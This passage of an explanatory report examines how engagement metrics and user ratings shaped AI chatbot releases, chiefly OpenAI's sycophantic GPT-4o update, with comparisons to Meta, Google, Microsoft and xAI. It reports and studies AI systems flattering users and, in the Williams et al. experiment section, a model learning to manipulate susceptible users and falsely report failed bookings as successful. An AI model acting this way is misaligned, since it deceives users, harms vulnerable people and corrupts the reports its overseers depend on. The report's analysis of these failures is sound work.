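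The same arithmetic can explain how changes that each look harmless cause trouble together, which is what OpenAI thinks happened. If the main reward has a weight of 1, the candid answer leads by 0.2. Adding thumbs ratings with a weight of 0.3 narrows that lead by 0.15. Another change, perhaps to how the model uses memory, might narrow it by 0.08. Neither change alone puts the flattering answer ahead, but together they give it a lead of 0.03. Separate tests of the two changes would have found no problem in cases like this one.

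The thumbs reward is the best-supported cause of the real shift, but how much it contributed is uncertain. The Times account supports OpenAI's explanation, reporting that the teams that analyzed HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Retraining HH without the thumbs reward and comparing the two versions would be a cleaner test, but OpenAI doesn't describe doing this.

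OpenAI trained HH partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test that was supposed to catch such problems also included users' ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to look good. Meta's team caught the failure of its twelfth character model because its live test measured something other than the reward. At OpenAI, the only independent check came from the people chatting with HH, and the company overruled them.

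Nothing in either account suggests that daily return was part of HH's reward, but it was among the results that made HH the winner. HH's tendency to prolong conversations also doesn't prove that OpenAI trained it on their length. By contrast, the model that Meta trained on hearts asked fewer follow-up questions and said goodbye too often. What a model learns from approval seems to depend on when users tend to give it.

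### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to let users choose among several default personalities and to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." In a longer post on May 2, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add an optional early-access phase for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even if the A/B test looks good.

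The promise to block releases directly addresses the decision that went wrong. The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to assess because OpenAI doesn't define the term. If OpenAI asks people months later whether ChatGPT's advice served them well, the promise would correct for flattery. If it uses retention instead, return visits would go from informing the release decision to shaping the model through feedback, and training could still reward flattery.

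Three months later, Georgetown Law found that outsiders couldn't confirm that OpenAI had made the changes. The company had published only general summaries of its fixes, and it hadn't disclosed who approved the April update or what score a model needed for release. The models' behavior provides some indirect evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, though some users found it cold.

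### Training on users who are easy to please

Months before the April update, Williams and colleagues had tested what a model might learn from thumbs ratings if some users reward harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and had other language models simulate the users and rate the replies. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which suits thumbs ratings because it is designed for individual answers marked good or bad rather than pairs of answers. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training until the ratings stopped improving.

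The model learned a different harmful behavior in each of four kinds of conversation. When users wanted support for giving in to a temptation such as drugs or theft, it encouraged them. When a booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through, because the simulated users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one. When users were deciding whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, it left out the risks. On political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had mostly behaved well.

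Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only a few users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their character, and it gave harmful encouragement only to them and sensible advice to everyone else. This strategy maximized its reward, because encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%.

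An A/B test could easily miss behavior like this. Suppose the susceptible 2% start giving a thumbs-up 90% of the time instead of 40%, while everyone else rates as before. The overall rate rises by one percentage point, which a lab would see as a modest improvement. In the experiment itself, the harmful models also often scored about the same as the original on standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible.

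The team tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety examples helped little, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, though it improved the models' scores on the public tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but it backfired in the booking task, where the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of their trips.

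These results show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens in real products. The researchers simulated the users, built in their weaknesses, and concede that the setup with undecided users was unrealistic. They also used small models, with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The argument about targeting depends less on these details. A chatbot usually has no information about a paid grader, so it can learn only what pleases graders on average. But it may have a lot of information about a user, and training on users' own ratings encourages it to use that information.

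### How much do people like flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published the largest set of experiments discussed here on whether real people reward sycophancy. They first tested 11 models and found that these affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

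The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot to be either about as sycophantic as commercial models or not sycophantic.

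In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions (a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale). Cheng and colleagues' preprint of October 2025 had already reported the live chats and one of the imagined disputes. The published version adds an experiment in which participants believed the same replies came from either a person or an AI. They thought less of advice labeled as coming from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

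The paper's claim that sycophancy "drives engagement" goes further than these findings support. Participants reported their intention to return after a single session, but nobody tracked whether they did. The study also effectively compared approval with disapproval, because people tended to read neutral replies as approving, so some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism. The difference between two release candidates at a lab is much smaller. HH's higher rate of daily return is more direct evidence about actual visits, but it comes from employees' recollections and has no published figure.

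A later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), used a choice instead of ratings. 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with 33% expected by chance, while the other 45% preferred one that didn't flatter them. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A user's sincere preference for a chatbot can therefore be a poor measure of how good its advice is.

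*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found no link between how sycophantic people thought a chatbot was and whether they intended to use it. The overall score combines traits that had opposite effects. People were more willing to use a chatbot that seemed excited (a correlation of about 0.3) and less willing to use one that seemed obsequious (about −0.2). Uncritical agreement made almost no difference. This suggests people enjoy enthusiasm but dislike groveling when they notice it. Similarly, when Han and colleagues trained Meta AI on heart reactions, it became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

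HH may have won its A/B test and then met with ridicule partly because a warm answer to one's own question can seem enthusiastic, while a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a soggy cereal cafe looks like groveling. The people who complain in public are also not typical users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed user discussions and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of them, mostly that it could validate harmful thoughts. Other users valued ChatGPT's validation as emotional support.

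### Can other rewards keep approval in check?

Supporters of user signals don't propose to train on them alone. Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts shows what it costs to balance them against other rewards:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

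They judged the lighter weight a healthy compromise, and it avoided the repeated goodbyes of the heavier one. But it still nearly tripled the share of replies containing "bye," while producing only about a third of the heavier weight's gain in hearts. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an independent check on the user's judgment may matter most.

Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, counting hearts only if the answer already has a high helpfulness score. In the business plan example, requiring at least 0.7 on the main reward would rule out the flattering answer no matter how much weight thumbs carried. This is a much better safeguard than a fixed weight, provided the main reward gives flattering answers low scores.

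Paid graders also like agreement, so a model's reward can favor it even before user approval is added. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 Anthropic study of 266 common misconceptions, in which models trained on human preferences often favored a well-written answer that confirmed the mistake over an accurate one. A lab that adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to such a reward adds to an existing bias. It also needs a separate test for sycophancy, which OpenAI lacked when it released HH.

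## How have daily use and retention shaped decisions about ChatGPT?

By April 2025, OpenAI had been counting return visits for about two years. It released HH that month partly because more test users came back to it each day. Executives have described some of this on the record, employees have leaked memos and messages, and unnamed sources have told reporters about particular decisions. A leaked memo is usually better evidence of what managers wanted than an interview, because its author wasn't writing for the public, but outsiders have seen only the phrases reporters chose to quote from these memos.

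### OpenAI starts counting

Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI later bought the company. The tracking was controversial among researchers, who had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. Turley recalls them asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not."

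His account shows that OpenAI measures use, but not that it tunes models on the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add, without naming a source, that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by April 2025. The choice of HH is the best-documented case of a return rate influencing which model OpenAI released, though the evidence comes from four unnamed employees. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, says the company aims for "healthy engagement," meaning that people return because ChatGPT helps them.

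### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and withdrew GPT-4o from everyone below the $200-a-month Pro plan. GPT-5's responses were less flattering, and some users felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Platformer describes this as one of many launch decisions the company reversed in a week.

Turley explained the reversal to Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*. Heath asked whether the complaints had hurt usage, and Turley said that growth looked "great," although it was only four days after the launch. Heath asked why OpenAI would pay to run an old model if usage was fine. Turley replied that a good product has to serve both its heaviest users and the average one, and that the data might not show how heavy users feel. He thinks "near-term, metrics-driven decisions" usually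 ruin a product.

This is good evidence that strong metrics don't determine every decision at OpenAI. It isn't evidence of restraint, because the company gave a more flattering model back to the people most attached to it. Turley said that being someone's only friend "doesn't feel like the type of thing that I wanted to build," yet he also promised to bring GPT-4o's warmth to GPT-5. Concern for long-term retention explains the decision better, since the people who got GPT-4o back were subscribers who could cancel.

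GPT-5's cooler tone may be a better example of restraint, since OpenAI had just seen how well flattery did in a live test. But Turley's early figures suggest that the company didn't expect to lose users over it. ChatGPT's growth did begin to slow after the launch, though, according to the technology news site The Information. Users had complained about GPT-5's personality and about a smaller improvement in ability than they expected, so the tone may explain only part of the slowdown.

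GPT-5 also came with a router, which sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. Shortly after the launch, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI later rolled it back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites one unnamed source who says the router reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to reply. The drop in daily use may not have been the deciding factor, since reasoning models also cost more to run and OpenAI pointed to user feedback.

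If the source is right, OpenAI gave up some better answers to get more daily visits. The decision is also consistent with its claim about time spent, since slow answers keep people in the app longer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a similar choice in January 2026, when the company shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time because "users prefer faster responses." It shortened the time slightly again in February after testing. In both cases, OpenAI changed which finished version people got, or how long it thought, without necessarily retraining anything.

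### The October and December memos

In October 2025, Turley declared a "code orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a list of goals, one of which was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of this from four employees with access to the company's Slack, so it is a leaked document that unnamed sources described. (The Wall Street Journal also reports an earlier "code orange," which concerned sycophancy. The two had nearly opposite purposes.)

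The October memo shows the fourth route, in which a target determines what staff work on. It is the clearest evidence of any usage goal at OpenAI. It came two months after the company's statement about time spent, but a goal for daily users doesn't contradict that statement. The memo is weaker evidence about training, because staff could have pursued the 5% target with faster answers, better search or more reminders, without changing the model's personality.

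Turley's complaint about connecting with users suggests that personality was part of the plan, and OpenAI's next steps support this. Altman announced the same month that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. When it retired GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from subscribers who preferred the old model had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This confirms that some users' preferences changed later models, but it doesn't show whether they did so through a reward, the choice of training examples or instructions to staff.

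Altman went further in his "code red" memo of early December. He called for "better use of user signals" and told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues quote from the memo, which was also leaked. They describe user signals as a source of training data, so Altman was using an instruction to staff (the fourth route) to increase use of the first two, reward and training data. The memo doesn't show what staff trained afterward.

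In the Journal's article, the evidence that signals of user approval work comes from internal dashboards that track daily active users. A participant, whom the Journal doesn't name, credited the signals with a "wow" rise in daily users. This suggests that OpenAI trains on approval and judges the result by daily use. Daily use would then determine which rewards the company keeps, though it wouldn't be a reward itself. It is uncertain how much of the rise came from the signals, because ChatGPT was growing quickly anyway and the claim rests on a participant's impression rather than a published comparison.

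### What an A/B test can detect

A goal of 5% more daily users sounds too small to require any dramatic change in the model, and the statistics of A/B tests bear this out. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its test groups, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a million users get the current model, another million get a candidate, and about half of each group returns the following week. The 95% margin on the difference between the groups is

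margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the retention rate and n is the number of users in each group. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000,000, the margin is about 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. If the two models were really equally good at bringing people back, chance alone would produce a larger gap in only about one test in twenty.

A candidate that raised retention from 50% to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%, would stand out clearly. Five such gains compound to 5.1%. If daily use rose by the same proportion as retention, five small updates would meet the October goal, and few users would notice any one of them.

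The same test can also detect rare harms. If a harm affects 1 user in 1,000, there should be about 1,000 cases in each group. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is then about 88 cases, or about 9%, so a lab that counted the cases could easily detect an update that increased the harm by a fifth.

In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After GPT-5 came out, the team led by Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analyzed a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries equate to 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%. A test with a million users per group could compare the first rate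 between groups to within about 10% and the second to within about 7%.

Retention can't replace such a count. If the candidate doubles a harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000 users, and everyone newly harmed stops using ChatGPT, retention falls by only 0.05 points, because only half of them would have returned otherwise. That is well within the margin of 0.14. If the newly harmed users instead become dependent and all return, retention rises by 0.05 points. The test wouldn't show a clear change in either case, and in the second the harm would count slightly in the candidate's favor.

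Counting harms is harder than counting visits, because a program has to read conversations and judge them. If it wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 1,000, the number of apparent cases would double and the margin of error would grow from 9% to about 12% of the true rate, but a comparison would still be worth making. Slow harms are a bigger problem, since a week-long test will miss a dependency that takes three months to develop.

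OpenAI has withdrawn at least one update because a guardrail metric, a count of bad outcomes, got worse. According to its release notes, in June 2025 it rolled back an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

### The target of one billion weekly users

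OpenAI also wanted ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly active users by the end of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites unnamed people who told the Journal that the company missed this target and that too many subscribers were leaving. Ynet's *OpenAI misses growth targets as costs soar ahead of planned IPO*, which draws on the same Journal report, mentions high churn, or poor retention, among existing users.

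Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, responded in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026) that the company is "beating our plan at the highest level," but declined to claim that it hit every target.

OpenAI has announced weekly users more regularly than any other figure. The dates and totals below come from a list in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The growth rates are calculated from those dates and totals, assuming the last interval was two months.

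| Period | Weekly users | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | |
| July 2025 | about 700 million | 9% |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 5% |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | 3% |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion | 2% |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 10% |

The slowdown after July 2025 fits the reports about GPT-5, but the recovery that OpenAI described early in 2026 is harder to see in the user counts. The Information reports that OpenAI's leaders told investors growth had picked up again thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and better at workplace tasks. They also told investors that they expected 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. In a leaked Slack message from February, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was back above 10% monthly growth, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to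 over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026). At that rate, 900 million weekly users in February would have become about 1.6 billion by August. The actual figure in August was just over a billion, so either the growth didn't last or Altman meant a different measure.

According to a second-hand report of a private meeting, OpenAI's leaders told investors that a warmer personality was one reason for ChatGPT's growth. Just months earlier, an update that made ChatGPT flatter users had embarrassed the company. Even if the recovery was brief, the leaders' explanation suggests that they see tone as a way to influence user numbers.

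Headlines from the summer of 2026 made OpenAI seem closer to its target of a billion weekly users than it was. In June OpenAI announced a billion monthly users, and the headline of AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), published on July 31, didn't specify the period. The Information reported that figures OpenAI shared internally in July were still just short of a billion weekly users, seven months after the target date. OpenAI passed a billion weekly users in August.

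Growth then accelerated. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told Kantrowitz in November that weekly users had risen from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in 60 days, and that "we're staying very focused on how fast ChatGPT is growing." But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* dates the 1.2 billion figure to late September, and OpenAI's figure at a briefing on December 2 was still "more than 1.2 billion," according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The rapid growth may have ended by then. OpenAI also said at the briefing that more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT.

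These targets document only the fourth route, and they are weaker evidence about tuning than the October memo, because a company can add weekly users by entering new countries or cutting prices. They do show that OpenAI readily sets goals for use. Palazzolo and Muppidi's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?* describes an internal goal for ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks such as ordering groceries for a dinner party. OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it, and missed that goal too. At least one of the product's goals was therefore about reach, although task completion would have been an obvious measure.

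### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, two weeks after announcing the decision. It gave two reasons: GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth people had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Altman had promised the previous August that usage would help determine the retirement date (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

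The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because only paying users could choose it. OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers and 900 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI calculated the share from all weekly users, about 900,000 people were choosing GPT-4o each day, or nearly 2% of subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but that assumption is probably too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions.

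OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o fits a long view of retention at least as well as it fits restraint. Devoted users begged the company to keep the model, and some of them probably canceled when it didn't. But OpenAI had little to lose. Even if all of those users had left, the loss would have been a fiftieth of the 5% gain that Turley wanted in October, and the company would no longer have had to pay to run an old model. It had also moved much of GPT-4o's appeal into its successors. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, but it didn't mention safety as a reason when it announced the retirement.

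### Fewer invitations to keep talking

On March 16, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model, to end fewer answers with teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Teasers are meant to get users to send another message, and OpenAI had a reason to want more messages because it had begun testing ads five weeks earlier. The update is therefore the best evidence in the record that OpenAI held back from maximizing messages. It isn't evidence of similar restraint about retention, because teasers irritate people and using fewer may well bring more users back the next day.

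The next default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, followed in May. It asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice, and OpenAI says it made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes topics such as medicine and law. It also draws more on past chats, uploaded files and, if connected, Gmail. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* points out that these changes could make people rely more on ChatGPT.

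Fewer follow-up questions should shorten visits, while better memory gives people a reason to return. OpenAI first offered the enhanced personalization to Plus and Pro subscribers, whose monthly payments stop if they leave. It may have made both changes because it valued return visits over long ones, or simply because it wanted a better assistant. OpenAI announced them as quality improvements, without giving figures for messages per visit or retention before and after.

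## What do other frontier labs measure?

OpenAI's rivals also count their users, but most reveal little about how those counts affect the model. The exception is Meta, which has trained a model on users' heart reactions and chosen which AI characters to release partly by how much people engaged with them, as Han, Nie and their colleagues describe. The evidence about Google, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic comes mostly from figures given to investors, executives' remarks, court records and leaks.

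### Google reports months and rarely days

In October 2026 Sundar Pichai, CEO of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said that the Gemini app had reached one billion users. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that these are monthly users. Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) doesn't specify the period.

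Google regularly updates the monthly count. The daily figures below come from a slide in an antitrust case. 9to5Google's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing* describes the slide.

| Date | Monthly users | Daily users | DAU / MAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million | 9 million | 10% |
| March 2025 | 350 million | 35 million | 10% |
| October 2025 | 650 million | | |
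| February 2026 | 750 million | | |
| July 2026 | 950 million | | |
| October 2026 | 1 billion | | |

Gemini's ratio of daily to monthly users was 10%, which means the average monthly user opened it on about three days in 30. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the monthly count almost quadrupled while the ratio stayed the same. Google was gaining users very quickly, but the average user wasn't coming back more often, which investors couldn't have seen from the monthly count alone.

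An outside estimate suggests that Gemini's ratio of daily to monthly users was still low a year later. UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* cites February 2026 data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which put Gemini at 82 million daily users and ChatGPT at 440 million. Gemini's 82 million is about 11% of the 750 million monthly users Google reported that month. This percentage is rough because it divides Sensor Tower's estimate by Google's count, but it is close to the court figures. ChatGPT had about five times as many daily users as Gemini, even though its headline figure of 900 million weekly users was not much higher than Gemini's monthly figure.

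In Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai said that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year, but he didn't give the number. Gemini had 350 million monthly users in March 2025 and kept growing, so its monthly users rose at most 2.7-fold in the year to July 2026. If daily users tripled, the ratio of daily to monthly users must have risen by at least a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%. The increase was probably larger, because Gemini had almost certainly passed 350 million monthly users by July 2025.

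Google is vaguer about how much each person uses the app. In Google's *Q4 earnings call* of February 2026, Pichai reported "significantly higher engagement per user" since the release of Gemini 3, which could refer to minutes, messages or days. In October 2025, Google (2025) said that queries had tripled since the second quarter. Monthly users can't have doubled in that time, so each user was sending at least 60% more queries on average. At least one of Google's engagement measures is therefore a count of messages.

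Google has also set a target for user numbers. 9to5Google (2025) mentions a report that Pichai wanted Gemini to have 500 million users by the end of 2025, a goal the app passed by October. One reason was Nano Banana, an image generation and editing model that Google credited with 23 million new users in September. A popular image tool can help meet such a target without changing how the chatbot talks.

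None of these figures shows what Google rewards when it tunes Gemini. Google also has an unusual financial incentive, because people who ask a chatbot may skip a search page full of ads. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* attributes slower growth in Google's search advertising partly to AI queries that carry no ads. More Gemini use could therefore cost Google money until it finds a way to charge for it. Rijo writes that Google plans to introduce agents in Search first and earn money from them later.

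### Meta wants people to come back

The usage figure at the top of Meta's quarterly results is the number of people who use at least one of its apps on a given day. Meta (2026) reported an average of 3.64 billion for September 2026. That total includes people who use WhatsApp only for messaging, so it can't show how many use the Meta AI assistant inside the app.

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that shops, manages email and runs other errands, in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. By the October earnings call, more than 10 million people had used it, and about 25% of users used it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said this was more than twice the level at which Threads, Meta's text-based social network, started.

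Meta's weekly user count for Muse depends heavily on how it defines a user. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from the first weeks after launch, when more than 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one prompt and more than 4 million used it "in some way." The broader definition raises the count by roughly a third and suits an agent that works in the background, but it is weaker evidence that people wanted something from Muse that week.

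Zuckerberg added that Muse's earliest users have shown better retention the longer they use it. This can happen even if nobody comes to like the product more, because the less interested users leave sooner. Suppose 100 people try Muse. Twenty of them return every week, and each week half of the others still using it leave for good. Weekly retention is then 60% in the first week (60 of 100), 67% in the second (40 of 60) and 75% in the third (30 of 40).

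Outside data offer some support for Meta's claim of a strong start. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* cites a Sensor Tower estimate of 23% for Muse's 14-day retention, compared with an average of 16% for rivals including ChatGPT, Grok and Claude. But Muse's users in its first weeks were early adopters in two countries and may differ from users of older products.

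A 2025 leak connects retention to the training of Meta's chatbots. Business Insider obtained guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labeling company, for a Meta project known there as Omni, which trained customizable chatbots to message people first. According to the guidelines, quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project would "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention." In one sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks and offers to recommend a film. Meta confirmed that it was testing follow-up messages, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*.

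Meta limited when its chatbots could message users first. The Decoder reports that a chatbot could do so only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could then send only one follow-up. Anyone who replies to that one message still becomes an active user again, even though the chatbot started the exchange, so a team that judges the feature by retention would count the reply as a success.

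The guidelines are good evidence of purpose, because contractors learned from them what the work was for, but they don't show that a predicted retention rate served as a reward. They also concern characters that people make in AI Studio, Meta's chatbot-building tool, and the main assistant may follow different rules. Based on the guidelines and the published experiments on its AI characters, Meta still has the best-documented link of any company between return visits and the training of a consumer chatbot.

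Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases that Muse arranges and to sell subscriptions to heavy users, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. The fee would reward Meta for finished tasks instead of long conversations, but only for tasks that end in a sale. Meta would earn no fee when Muse advises someone to keep their old washing machine.

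Meta's recent experience also shows that pursuing attention can be expensive. In August 2026 it agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to about $18.59 billion to settle litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health. It also accepted measures to limit how much children and teenagers use social media, as TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports. The settlement concerned social networks rather than chatbots.

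### Microsoft's successful sessions

Microsoft is the only one of the five whose AI chief has publicly named a measure of success other than use as his priority for a consumer chatbot. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then in charge of Copilot, said in Reuters' *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot* that "I really, really focus the team on SSR, the rate of successful sessions." In its simplest form this is

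SSR = sessions judged successful / all sessions

*Microsoft Prioritizes Successful Sessions to Track Copilot Growth* (Bizz Buzz, 2025) reports that Microsoft uses an AI model to read anonymized logs and gauge the user's sentiment. The successful session rate (SSR) is therefore closer to an estimate of satisfaction than a count of completed tasks. A session could count as successful if the user thanks Copilot for a wrong answer, and it may be hard to classify if the user gets the right answer and leaves without responding.

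Suleyman told Reuters that his division still tracked daily and weekly users and the intensity of use, so Bizz Buzz probably overstates the change when it writes that this analysis has replaced traditional metrics such as time spent. He ranked SSR above user counts and intensity of use, much as OpenAI ranked getting things done above time spent in its August 2025 post. Suleyman went further than OpenAI by naming a metric and outlining how Microsoft computes it, but he didn't publish the rate or the judging model's instructions or error rate.

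Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* sampled 45,000 anonymous users of Bing Chat, Copilot's predecessor, from May 2024. It grouped them by weekly active chat sessions: one for light users, two or three for medium, and four or more for heavy. A classifier then labeled which conversations involved knowledge work, and heavy users had the highest share of these conversations. The study analyzed finished conversations and doesn't describe using the labels to tune a model.

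Microsoft reorganized Copilot in March 2026. Suleyman moved to developing frontier models, and Jacob Andreou, previously Microsoft AI's head of product and growth, took over Copilot for both consumers and businesses. Microsoft had reason to want growth, since Sensor Tower estimated that Copilot had about 6 million daily users in February. But Andreou's previous role is weak evidence that daily use has replaced SSR.

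Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited both usage and satisfaction in October 2026. According to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*, he said Copilot's daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, while user satisfaction had risen by nearly 20% in the quarter to a new record. Without starting levels, readers can't tell whether satisfaction went from 50% to 60% or from 75% to 90%. Nadella was also describing a new version of Copilot that combines chat with coding and other agents. If Microsoft now counts everyone who uses any part of it, some of the growth may come from combining the products, and satisfied programmers could raise the average even if satisfaction with the consumer chatbot hasn't changed.

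Suleyman told Semafor in June 2026 that Microsoft was tuning its models to work well with GitHub Copilot, its coding tool, and needed to see the tool in real use to do so. Microsoft had told employees in some divisions that it would cut off their access to Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool, partly for this reason and partly to save money. A company can therefore want more use because it provides data for improving the model, even if that use earns no money. But Suleyman was talking about programmers, and his comments don't show that Microsoft trains the consumer Copilot on successful sessions.

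### xAI and active seconds

Elon Musk reportedly pushed for time spent as a success metric at xAI. He had already promoted a similar metric, "total user seconds," at his social network X in January 2024. Fortune (2024) called it "purposefully vague." No competitor used it, Musk didn't explain whether it added up all users' time, and his seven-day average covered the holidays, when many people were off work and using their phones.

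Musk became a constant presence at xAI after leaving his government role in May 2025. He repeatedly championed "user active seconds" in meetings as a detailed measure of how long people spent with Grok, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation. A team can raise total active seconds by attracting more people or by keeping the same people longer. Companionship and sexual role-play can keep people longer because these conversations have no natural end.

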